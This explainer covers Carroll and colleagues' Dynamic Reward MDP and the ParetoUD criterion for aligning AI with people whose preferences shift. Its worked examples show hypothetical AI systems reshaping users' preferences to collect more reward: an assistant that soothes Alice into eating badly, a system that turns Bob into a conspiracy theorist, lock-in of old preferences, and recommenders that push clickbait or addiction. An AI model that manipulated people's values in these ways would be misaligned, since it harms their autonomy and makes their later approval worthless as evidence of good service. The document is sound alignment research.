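# ParetoUD (Pareto unambiguous desirability): an alignment criterion for people whose preferences change

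## The problem: an AI that can change what a person wants

ParetoUD (Pareto unambiguous desirability) is a criterion for how an AI system should act when a person's preferences change and the system can influence the change. It accepts a way of acting only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, and only if no alternative is better for some of those versions and worse for none. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proposed it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, along with a mathematical framework for stating such criteria and seven competing criteria for comparison.

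Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, usually represents what a person wants with a single reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions. At each time step, the world is in some state s from a set S, and the AI picks an action a from a set A. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. A policy π specifies what the AI does in each situation. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, the horizon H.

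Carroll and colleagues show where this fails with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order her fast food. A single reward function has to give the fast-food order one score. A low score favors her first instruction, a high score favors her second, and a score in between is a compromise she never asked for.

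Serving Alice differs from serving two people who disagree, because the assistant can change what she wants. Suppose developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health brings more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It will then soothe her, and she will end up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She will endorse what the assistant did, even though it would have horrified her at the start. Since the assistant helped to change her preferences, her later approval is poor evidence that it served her well.

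### A model with many selves

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which puts the person inside the model. It is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers whatever in the person affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
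- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is a joint transition function. It gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as their surroundings.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ.

A "self" is the person in one cognitive state, with the reward function that goes with it. Each self can score any step, including steps that the AI takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk, and he may have different views once he is drunk. Every step therefore has one score from each self, and the model does not give priority to the self who experiences the step.

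It follows that each self can also rate a whole policy. The expected utility of policy π for the self θ is

EU_θ(π) = E_π [ Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

The θ on the reward function stays fixed throughout the sum, even if the person passes through several cognitive states. Because R_θ depends only on states of the world and actions, a self can object to the actions that would change it into a different self, but it cannot directly object to the change itself. Carroll and colleagues list this among the limitations of their formalism.

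Carroll and colleagues use "reward function" to mean the output of a state-of-the-art reward-learning method, applied to a person as they are now to learn how they would currently evaluate any given step. The method would almost certainly return different functions for the same person eighty years apart, and it may do so over much shorter gaps. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. When shown the same pair of patients again, participants changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and found that two models of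 the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

Some of that instability is noise, as Keswani and colleagues stress, and a good method would filter it out. The DR-MDP doesn't specify how much to filter. Existing methods mix preferences with moods, mistaken beliefs and cognitive biases. For example, they may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Anything the best available method fails to separate out will appear as a change in the reward function. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of appetite after breakfast, or a change of belief about the world, should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that anyone can draw the line cleanly in practice.

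Carroll and colleagues see only two ways to recover a person's true reward function, the one that their passing states distort. The learning method could correct for every bias in what people say and do, but this would require a complete model of human error, which nobody has. Or the person could give feedback from an ideal state of mind, fully informed and perfectly calm, but nobody can enter that state. This argument leaves open whether a true reward function exists, though Carroll and colleagues have doubts about that too. A designer who cannot recover it is left with several reward functions that disagree.

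The set Θ contains only reachable cognitive states, meaning those with a nonzero probability of occurring at some time under at least one policy. This excludes the ideal observer but includes selves that would exist only if the AI took unusual steps to create them, and these selves have reward functions too. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows all the reward functions and how they evolve. They chose this generous assumption so that any remaining difficulty cannot be blamed on ignorance of what people want.

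### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's simplest example has one state of the world and two cognitive states, natural and influenced, for a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can either do nothing or expose him to conspiracy theories. Exposure puts him in the influenced state at the next step, which makes him a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing puts him in the natural state at the next step, whichever state he was in before. He starts in the natural state. Bob's natural and influenced selves score a single step as follows.

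| | The AI does nothing | The AI influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies no matter what state Bob is in when the step occurs. Natural Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories even at times when he would believe them, and influenced Bob wants to see them even at times when he would have lost interest.

If a policy influences Bob on k of the H steps, natural Bob rates it at 10H − 110k in total, and influenced Bob rates it at 200k − 100H. Natural Bob's rating is highest when k is zero and influenced Bob's is highest when k equals H, so no policy is best for both. Over ten steps, for example, natural Bob rates constant inaction at 100 and constant influence at −1,000, while influenced Bob rates them at −1,000 and 1,000.

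Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when, as here, no single policy is optimal for all the reachable reward functions. If influenced Bob also preferred inaction, even slightly, constant inaction would be optimal for both selves, and the problem would be unambiguous even if they scored policies differently. An ordinary MDP is never ambiguous because it has only one self.

The numbers are invented, but the authors say they resemble what a reward-learning method could return if it asked Bob in each state to put values on the two actions. Someone with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists might well report that he would hate to be fed such material, perhaps most of all if he had become one. The ambiguity depends very little on the sizes of the numbers, since in this example it requires only that natural Bob prefers inaction and influenced Bob prefers influence. The sizes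 matter when someone wants to trade one self's gains against the other's losses. Natural Bob loses 110 points from each step of influence and influenced Bob gains 200, but the two may not be scoring on the same scale.

Most people will feel that natural Bob should win, because the other Bob is a product of the AI's meddling. But the DR-MDP doesn't specify which Bob should win. In the paper's second example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana off the couch or leave her alone. Tired Diana does not want nudges and energised Diana does, and the scores and transitions are identical to Bob's. Yet many people would side with energised Diana, the self whom the AI brings about. If both intuitions are right, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can match both. Carroll and colleagues admit that the argument depends on how much the two models leave out, but they reply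 that any model a designer could actually learn will leave out a good deal.

Deciding which policies count as aligned in a DR-MDP therefore requires a rule from outside the model, called a criterion. Choosing a criterion means choosing whose scores count. These could be the scores of the self at the start, of the self at the end, of each self for its own moments, or of all of them at once. In *Constructive Alignment*, a later proposal that builds on the DR-MDP, Kanwal and Tran (2026) also conclude that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

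### Can a single reward function be rescued?

A reader who knows MDPs may suspect that this machinery is unnecessary, because we could include θ in the state and write one reward function that depends on it. Bob's mood would then be one more fact about the world, like the weather, and the ordinary theory would apply.

The single function needs one reward for the step on which the AI influences natural Bob, but natural Bob scores that step −100 and influenced Bob scores it 100. The obvious convention, using the score of the self who is present when the step begins, is itself a contestable criterion called real-time reward, one of the seven rivals to ParetoUD. It also ignores the self who exists when the step ends, for no stated reason. Without some such convention, the designer cannot assign the step a reward.

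A theorem in the paper's appendix makes the relation exact. Let ξ be a trajectory, the full record of states, cognitive states and actions from start to finish, and let U(ξ) be a criterion that gives each trajectory a number. From any DR-MDP and any such U one can build an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. The construction stores the whole history in the state, pays a reward of zero on every step but the last, and on the last step pays U(ξ). So the objector is right that one fixed reward function is enough, provided that U is already in hand. The construction takes U as an input and offers no help in finding it. (The theorem covers criteria that score trajectories. ParetoUD works differently, by comparing the expected utilities of whole policies, self by self.)

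### What counts as influence

The AI influences Bob when it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, but people also change without an AI, so a general definition of influence needs a point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues assume that one of the AI's actions amounts to doing nothing. The inaction policy, π_noop, always takes that action. The notation makes "doing nothing" look clearer than it is for a real product.

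The natural evolution of the reward function is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, up to the last step) under the inaction policy. A policy influences the reward function if it produces any other distribution. Under inaction, Bob stays in the natural state throughout, so any policy that exposes him to conspiracy theories before the final step influences his reward function.

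This baseline is the path a person's preferences take while the AI does nothing, and they may drift, mature or decay along the way. Kanwal and Tran describe inaction as leaving the reward unchanged by construction, but the definition doesn't require that. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, inaction would have returned him to his natural state after one step. An AI that kept him a conspiracy theorist by feeding him theories would then be influencing him, even though his preferences stayed the same.

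A criterion creates an influence incentive when every policy that is optimal under it makes the reward function evolve differently than it naturally would. In Bob's case, with any horizon longer than one step, counting only influenced Bob's scores creates this incentive because constant influence is the only optimal policy. There is no such incentive if only natural Bob's scores count.

The definition is broader than the everyday meaning of "incentive" because it includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards an AI only for acting at random. The objective has nothing to do with the person, but if random actions happen to shift the person's preferences, it still creates an influence incentive under this definition. Earlier work would have called this influence accidental. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they doubt that accidental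 influence is reliably less harmful than other influence.

The word "influence" is neutral here. A tutoring system that gives a pupil a taste for algebra influences her reward function, just as the other system influences Bob's, and changing the person may be the main reason to build a tutor or therapy chatbot. A ban on all influence would also rule out these systems. ParetoUD instead permits influence provided that no self ends up worse off, by its own scores, than if the AI had done nothing.

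## What ParetoUD requires, and the case for it

ParetoUD uses every self's scores without adding them together. It combines two conditions, unambiguous desirability and Pareto efficiency, which Carroll and colleagues define separately.

Unambiguous desirability (UD) compares a policy with inaction. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if every self rates the policy at least as highly as it rates the AI doing nothing. A tie is enough, so inaction always qualifies. Let Π_UD be the set of all UD policies.

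Pareto efficiency excludes policies that waste an opportunity. A policy π in Π_UD is Pareto efficient if there is no other policy π′ in Π_UD such that

EU_θ(π′) ≥ EU_θ(π) for every θ in Θ, and EU_θ(π′) > EU_θ(π) for at least one θ.

A policy π′ with these two properties "dominates" π. A policy satisfies ParetoUD if it is in Π_UD and no other policy in Π_UD dominates it. An AI that follows ParetoUD therefore can't stay idle if it could make one self better off without making any other self worse off.

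These conditions apply to whole policies rather than single actions, and a policy's actions can depend on the state of the world, the person's cognitive state and the time step. Suppose every self of a language student scores a day of grammar drill at −2, a day of fluent conversation at 5 and a day without the tutor at 0. Each self then gives a total of 3 to a policy of drill on the first day and conversation on the second, and 0 to inaction. The policy is unambiguously desirable, even though every self would rather skip the drill if nothing followed it.

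The selves also don't have to agree on which policy is best. Each only has to judge a policy to be no worse than inaction, so a DR-MDP can be normatively ambiguous and still contain many UD policies.

### Bob over three steps

Bob's selves disagree too sharply for that. Take a horizon of three steps, and let n be the expected number of steps on which the AI exposes him to conspiracy theories. The earlier formulas for his selves' totals then become

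natural Bob: 30 − 110n

influenced Bob: −300 + 200n.

Inaction gives natural Bob a total of 30 and influenced Bob a total of −300. Influenced Bob would welcome any increase in n, but natural Bob's total is at least 30 only if n = 0, so ParetoUD requires that the AI never influence Bob.

Because n is an expected number, this result covers policies that randomise or delay exposure. A 1% chance of a single exposure gives natural Bob an expected 28.9, which is too low. Exposing Bob only at the last step, when his new beliefs have no time to affect anything in the model, doesn't help either, because natural Bob still scores that step −100.

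Bob's starting state does not matter either, since the totals depend only on n. Even if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, ParetoUD requires inaction, although influenced Bob rates it at −300, the lowest total he can give. UD does not protect him from this because it guarantees each self only as much as inaction would have given it.

In this example, any increase in n helps influenced Bob and hurts natural Bob, so no policy dominates another. Every policy is therefore efficient, even constant influence, which only UD excludes. But UD alone would allow an AI to do nothing for someone whose selves all wanted its help, so ParetoUD requires both conditions.

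### Three consequences of the definitions

Three facts about ParetoUD follow quickly from its definition. The proofs below are not from the paper.

In a finite DR-MDP, at least one policy always satisfies ParetoUD. Carroll and colleagues assert this without proving it, but the proof is short. Π_UD contains inaction, so it is not empty. The policy in Π_UD with the highest sum of expected utilities across all the selves is efficient, because any policy in Π_UD that dominated it would have a higher sum. If the AI can use only deterministic policies, there are finitely many, so one must have the highest sum. If the AI may randomise, a policy is a finite list of probabilities, and the sum varies continuously with them. Π_UD is then closed and bounded, so the sum reaches a maximum on it. The proof doesn't require the selves' utilities to be on the same scale, since any positive weights on the selves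 would also lead to an efficient policy, though perhaps a different one.

The definition of efficiency compares a UD policy only with other UD policies, but comparing it with all policies would give the same result. Suppose that some policy π′, UD or not, dominates a UD policy π. Then for every self

EU_θ(π′) ≥ EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop),

so π′ is UD after all. A UD policy that no UD policy dominates is therefore one that no policy dominates.

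This matters for a formula in the paper's appendix, which restates ParetoUD as a maximisation problem when the number of selves is finite:

max over π of PE(π) + Σ_θ 𝟙[EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)].

Here PE(π) is 1 if π is efficient among all policies and 0 otherwise, and the sum counts the selves who rate π at least as highly as inaction. The maximum is |Θ| + 1, the number of selves plus one. Carroll and colleagues explain that some policy always reaches it, and by the argument above, the policies that reach it are exactly the ParetoUD policies. In Bob's case, inaction reaches the maximum of 3, and every policy with any chance of influence gets 2. A policy that gets 2 is not nearly aligned, because it lacks a point only if natural Bob objects to it, and scores below the maximum have no meaning of their own.

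Finally, when there is no normative ambiguity, meaning that at least one policy is optimal for every self, ParetoUD selects exactly the policies that are optimal for every self. Let π* be such a policy. Every self rates it at least as highly as any other policy, including inaction, so it is UD and no policy dominates it. Conversely, if a policy π is suboptimal for even one self, π* is better for that self and no worse for the others, so π* dominates π and ParetoUD rejects π. Carroll and colleagues don't state this result, but it satisfies a requirement they argue for, that an AI should respect a person whose selves all agree. They show that real-time reward can fail to do so.

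### Which career for Taylor?

When the selves disagree, ParetoUD may accept many policies. The paper's example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system has a single step, in which it can either persuade Taylor to take up one of the careers or do nothing. Stuck Taylor likes both careers equally, while Taylor the cook prefers cooking and Taylor the teacher prefers teaching. All three rate staying stuck as the worst outcome. The scores below are invented to fit that description.

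| | The AI does nothing | The AI encourages cooking | The AI encourages teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

No policy is best for all three selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But every self prefers both careers to staying stuck, so both are unambiguously desirable (UD). Inaction is also UD, but both careers dominate it, so ParetoUD requires the AI to act. The cook's and the teacher's preferences both count, although at most one of these selves will ever exist.

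Carroll and colleagues list only the two careers as ParetoUD policies, but random mixtures of the two also qualify. If the AI encourages cooking with probability p and teaching otherwise, stuck Taylor's expected score is 10, the cook's is 5 + 5p and the teacher's is 10 − 5p. All three scores are above zero. Raising p increases the cook's score but lowers the teacher's, and adding any chance of inaction would lower all three, so no policy dominates the mixture and every p from 0 to 1 satisfies ParetoUD.

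Efficiency would rule out some options if there were a good compromise. Suppose the AI could also encourage Taylor to teach cookery, and that stuck Taylor scores this at 10 while the cook and the teacher each score it at 8. It would then dominate a coin toss between the original careers, which gives the cook and the teacher only 7.5 each. Cooking and teaching would still be efficient, since each is some self's favourite.

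So ParetoUD leaves the AI, or whoever built it, to decide what Taylor becomes. A developer who took commission from a cookery school could steer everyone in Taylor's position into cooking without violating ParetoUD. Taylor's later approval would not expose the bias, because Taylor will prefer whichever career the AI picked. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) describe a similar gap in a test for legal interventions, which asks whether people end up better off by their own judgement. They argue that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way.

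Carroll and colleagues suggest that a rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, could do better than an arbitrary pick. Such a rule might divide the gains over inaction fairly among the selves. They don't adopt one because they want to keep an advantage of ParetoUD, which is that it never compares one self's scores with another's. If natural Bob's scores were all a thousand times larger, the same policies would pass.

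Many fairness rules lack this property. One such rule is to make the smallest gain as large as possible. With the scores above, an AI following this rule would toss a coin, which gives the cook and the teacher 7.5 each. Suppose all of the teacher's scores were doubled, as if that self reported on a scale twice as long. Encouraging cooking would then give every self a gain of 10, and any chance of teaching would push the cook below that, so the AI would encourage cooking with certainty. Taylor the teacher would be worse off because that self used bigger numbers for the same preferences.

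John Nash's bargaining rule avoids this problem by maximising the product of the selves' gains. Doubling one self's scores doubles every product, so the same option still has the largest. In Taylor's case, the rule selects the coin toss on either scale. But its result depends on how the designer counts selves. If the model splits Taylor the cook into two cognitive states with identical scores, such as cheerful and tired, the cook's gain enters the product twice, and the rule selects cooking with certainty instead of the coin toss. Such duplicates don't change what ParetoUD permits, because a second copy of a self objects only where the first already does.

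### Influence without a theory of legitimacy

The main argument for ParetoUD is that it allows useful influence without requiring a general account of which influence is legitimate. Philosophers have not settled that question, and a designer who waits for an answer may have to forbid all influence, even by tutors and therapy chatbots. Carroll and colleagues instead ask whether the deployed policy is unambiguously better than the system not existing. People may want an AI to help them change faster than they would on their own, or in a different direction, and ParetoUD lets it do so where their selves share that aspiration.

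Suppose a pupil finds algebra dull but wants to pass her exam. If she rates the lessons above no lessons, and so does the later self who has come to enjoy algebra, the AI tutor may lead her to enjoy it. If she would rather be left alone, the tutor may not do so, however grateful the later self would be. The same rule protects Bob. An AI can create a self who approves of what it did, but that self's approval cannot outweigh another self's objection.

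Carroll and colleagues add that each of the seven rival criteria can select a policy that violates UD, meaning one that leaves at least one self worse off than if nobody had built the system. ParetoUD rules out such policies by definition, provided that the reward functions and the inaction baseline are right.

### Participation constraints and nudges

Carroll and colleagues took UD from individual rationality in game theory, also known as the participation constraint. An auction or contract satisfies it if every participant expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. In a DR-MDP, the selves are the participants, and inaction corresponds to staying out. The analogy is imperfect because a bidder can leave a bad auction, but natural Bob cannot leave once the AI has changed him, so the designer has to check the constraint for him beforehand. Bidders also exist whatever the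 outcome of the auction, whereas the AI's policy helps determine which selves exist.

A test from the ethics of nudges is closer to UD. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option, as when a canteen lists its healthy dishes first. In 2008, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Carroll and colleagues attribute this test to a 2019 paper by Paul and Sunstein, but according to Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), that paper criticises it. On Pettigrew's account, a nudge passes the test when people would be glad of it afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence, ample time and no irrational habits of thought. UD uses the reward functions as the learning method returns them, without idealising them in this way.

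Paul and Sunstein raised the problem that a nudge can change the values by which people later judge it. An obvious fix is to require that people approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues attribute a condition of this kind to Pettigrew and say that UD generalises it from single nudges to policies with many steps, though they note that his version uses a different kind of utility. But Pettigrew rejects plain before-and-after approval, and his own test contradicts UD in both of the cases he works through. In each case, a government considers nudging a childless person to adopt, and adopting would change the person's values.

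| Case | Self | Value of staying child-free | Value of being a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

These cases translate into single-step DR-MDPs in which inaction leaves the person child-free. UD rejects the nudge in Happy Parent because the earlier self prefers to stay child-free. In Unhappy Parent, both selves prefer parenthood, so UD accepts the nudge. Adopting is optimal for both selves, so ParetoUD accepts nothing else. Pettigrew thinks this nudge would be wrong because the person would swap a life they value at 120 for one they would come to value at 12. He considers it better to stay child-free with a slight regret.

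His own test replaces each self's values, which he calls local utilities, with global utilities. The global utility of an outcome is a weighted average of the local utilities of the selves who exist in it, with weights the person chooses. A nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. Suppose the person, before adopting, gives their present self three times the weight of their future self. In Happy Parent, parenthood is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free. If, after adopting, the parent gives more weight to their new self than to their old one, parenthood still has the higher global utility and the nudge is legitimate. In Unhappy Parent, parenthood is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge is not legitimate. UD gives the opposite answer in both cases, so neither test is a stricter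 version of the other.

Unhappy Parent shows a real drawback of not comparing selves. If 12 means the same to the later self as it would have meant to the earlier one, adopting is a disaster that ParetoUD fails to detect. But the later self may just use smaller numbers, in which case little has gone wrong. It is impossible to tell which is true from the scores alone.

Comparing the selves is also risky, because an AI that could produce selves with extreme enough scores might justify almost anything. In Happy Parent, the future self's enthusiasm is so great that the earlier calculation favours adoption as soon as that self has more than a thirtieth of the weight. Pettigrew partly guards against this by letting people give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. Carroll and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone would choose the weights across many decisions.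 If the person reconsiders the weights at each decision, even reasonable choices could add up to an inconsistent plan.

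## The seven rival criteria and what they would have the AI do

ParetoUD compares policies separately for each self, whereas the seven rival criteria that Carroll and colleagues examine give each step a single score. The seven differ mainly in whose score they use. Four rely on the judgement of particular selves. The other three are meant to stop the AI from influencing the person, or to remove its incentive to do so.

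In the table below, θₜ is the person's cognitive state when step t begins, and θ_H is their state after the last step. R(θ, t) is short for R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that the person in state θ gives to step t. The sums run over all H steps.

| Criterion | What the AI maximises, in expectation |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) |
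| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θ*, t), where the designer picks θ* |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) · R(θ, t) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the natural evolution of the reward function unchanged |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t), separately at each step |

### Relying on a self's judgement

Under real-time reward, each self scores the steps that happen while it exists. The argument is that only the present self experiences the moment, so no other self's opinion of it should matter.

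The example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows the problem with real-time reward. In his natural state, Bob scores the first exposure at −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and scores every further exposure at 100. Over two steps, constant influence totals 0, compared with 20 for inaction. Over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. Over three or more steps, an AI following real-time reward will therefore accept the low first score to turn Bob into someone who gives higher ones.

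Maximizing real-time reward can require an action that every self opposes. In an example from the paper's appendix, influencing a person puts them in a second cognitive state for the next step, and inaction returns them to the first. Both selves prefer inaction at every step. The first scores it at 5 and influence at 0, and the second scores it at 25 and influence at 20. Starting from the first state, influence followed by inaction earns a real-time reward of 0 + 25 = 25, while two steps of inaction earn 5 + 5 = 10. The gain comes entirely from replacing a self who gives low scores with one who gives high scores. ParetoUD requires constant inaction here because both selves agree that it is best.

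A defender of real-time reward could accept both results. If the scores measure how well a person's life is going at each moment, 25 is better than 10, and Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes that scores add up over time and that a point from one self is worth as much as a point from another. Both assumptions are contested. Their own criteria also add scores over time, so they mainly object to the comparison between selves. Even someone who accepts that comparison in principle would need a reward-learning method accurate enough to put the selves' scores on a common scale.

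A defender of real-time reward might answer that if natural Bob minded so much, he would have scored the first exposure low enough to outweigh all the later gains. But then influenced Bob could raise his own scores, natural Bob could lower his again, and so on without end. This doesn't refute real-time reward, but a designer who adopts it is relying on a common scale for both Bobs' scores, which nobody knows how to establish.

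Final reward uses the scores of the self who exists at the end. This has the benefit of hindsight, since people's wants and judgements tend to become more refined with time. But the AI can influence which self that is. In Bob's case, influence is optimal even over a single step, because exposure produces a final self who scores the exposure at 100, while inaction leaves a final self who scores inaction at only 10. Final reward ignores natural Bob's objection to the first exposure, which real-time reward at least counts.

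Initial reward uses the scores of the person's starting self. The argument is that if later changes in the person's preferences can't affect the AI's score, the AI has no reason to cause them. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and if chance returned him to his natural state, the AI would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the AI on Bob's current preferences may not help, because by then he will ask it to keep doing what it has been doing.

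Lock-in could also affect a therapy chatbot. If it learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have come to question them. The paper's appendix describes a milder case, based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which a player comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Suppose the player initially cares only about delivering plates. Under initial reward, a robot partner has an incentive to stop the player from ever handling onions, even when the player's help with them would raise the team's score, because the player might come to enjoy it. Under real-time reward, the robot has the opposite incentive. Each dish needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions collects more reward, and the robot could block the plates until the player switches.

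Under initial reward, the AI can also change a person into someone who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues show this with the "writer's curse", which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score each step of that life at −10. Initial reward counts only ambitious Derek's scores, which favour poetry throughout, so the AI makes him a poet and keeps him one. It would do the same if unhappy Derek scored each step at −10,000.

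Privileged reward uses a single reward function that the designer considers correct. It could belong to a self the person might become, or to an idealised version of them who is fully informed and free of bias. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this criterion if the chosen function leads to good behaviour, but the designer still has to decide which function that is. Choosing a self also doesn't guarantee that the AI will preserve it. If the designer privileges ambitious Derek's reward function, the AI will again turn him into an unhappy poet.

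### Trying to prevent influence

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in. It scores each step with the reward functions the person would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing, so that people can still mature. If a therapy client would have come to question his unhealthy thoughts anyway, it counts his later, wiser scores. But a person may not improve without the AI, and Derek doesn't. He would stay ambitious if the AI did nothing, so every step is scored with his ambitious reward function, and the AI makes him a poet. His ambitious reward function is still used after he has become a poet and no longer holds it.

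Constrained real-time reward, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, allows the AI only policies under which the person's reward function evolves exactly as it would if the AI did nothing. Among these, the AI picks the one with the highest real-time reward. It therefore cannot gain by making the person easier to please. But the constraint also rules out welcome influence, so if someone would sink into despair without help, the AI must let that happen.

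Under myopic reward, the AI maximises the present self's score at each step for that step alone, so it has no reason to change the person for the sake of future scores. In the paper's counterexample, a recommender system can show a user either news or clickbait. A user who still trusts the system scores clickbait higher, but seeing it leaves them disillusioned and lowers their later scores. A myopic system shows the clickbait anyway, because it ignores the effect on later scores.

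### How far ahead the AI plans

A short horizon has opposite effects in the Bob and clickbait examples. It removes the AI's incentive to influence Bob under real-time reward, but it keeps the AI from accounting for the downsides of influence in the clickbait case. A short horizon also prevents an AI from learning, during training, any form of influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows.

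Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about long horizons for a simple class of deterministic DR-MDPs. The person has two possible reward functions, and only a particular action by the AI can switch the person from the first to the second, permanently. Suppose that some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward after the switch than any policy can earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that is optimal under real-time reward causes the switch, because the reward lost in reaching the switch is fixed while the advantage grows with every later step. If switching loses 1,000 points and then gains one point per step, it yields a higher total when more than 1,000 steps remain.

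The theorem doesn't imply that a shorter horizon is always safer. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence is impossible at a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen onwards. The same change in horizon can also affect different kinds of influence differently. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a system that plans further ahead might learn to make its users addicted.

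It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Because that measure included later videos, the choices were less myopic than they looked. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will converge on the policy that is best over the whole session.

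### The criteria compared

The next table gives the optimal behaviour under each criterion, with a horizon of at least three steps for Bob. A tick means Carroll and colleagues consider the behaviour acceptable, and a cross means they consider it unacceptable. They stress that these are their own normative judgements, which readers may reject.

| Criterion | Bob and conspiracy theories | Derek and poetry | Clickbait |
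|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Always influence ✗ | Do nothing ✓ | News until the last step, then clickbait ✓ |
| Final | Always influence ✗ | Encourage him until the last step, then stop ✗ | News ✓ |
| Initial | Do nothing if he starts natural ✓; always influence if he starts influenced ✗ | Encourage him ✗ | Clickbait ✗ |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
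| Natural shifts | Do nothing ✓ | Encourage him ✗ | Clickbait ✗ |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing ✓ | Do nothing ✓ | News ✓ |
| Myopic | Do nothing while he is natural ✓; influence him while he is influenced ✗ | Encourage him ✗ | Clickbait while the user trusts the system ✗ |

Under final reward, the AI stops encouraging Derek at the last step, presumably so that he ends up ambitious again and approves of all the poetry he hated writing. Constrained real-time reward has the best record, but one of its ticks depends on how the paper defines the natural evolution of the reward function. That evolution ends with the person's state at the start of the last step. A strict reading of the constraint therefore allows clickbait on that step, because the resulting disillusionment comes too late to count.

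Carroll and colleagues claim that all seven criteria can violate unambiguous desirability. Over three steps, real-time reward and final reward both do so by selecting constant influence, which natural Bob rates at −300, compared with 30 for inaction.

Constrained real-time reward conflicts with ParetoUD less obviously, because it so often selects inaction. Suppose Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat well, loses her resolve every evening whatever the assistant does. (This version of her story is not from the paper.) Evening Alice scores a fast-food order at 5, morning Alice scores it at −5, and both score no order at 0. Ordering in the evening doesn't change how her preferences evolve, so the constraint allows it. Only evening Alice's score counts at that step, so the assistant places the order, and the day's total by morning Alice's scores is −5 instead of 0. Whether this is a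 fault depends on whether morning Alice should be able to veto the evening order. ParetoUD gives her that veto, but a defender of real-time reward would not.

### Which criteria current training resembles

When a person's preferences change, the training method settles whose scores count, even if nobody chose them deliberately. Carroll and colleagues match common methods to the criteria informally, under three assumptions:

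- The information available to the system reveals the person's cognitive state.
- People in the same cognitive state respond to the AI in the same way.
- The training data cover the situations and cognitive states that the system will meet in use.

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time optimise something like real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Most deployed recommenders optimise only for the next choice, which is closer to myopic reward.

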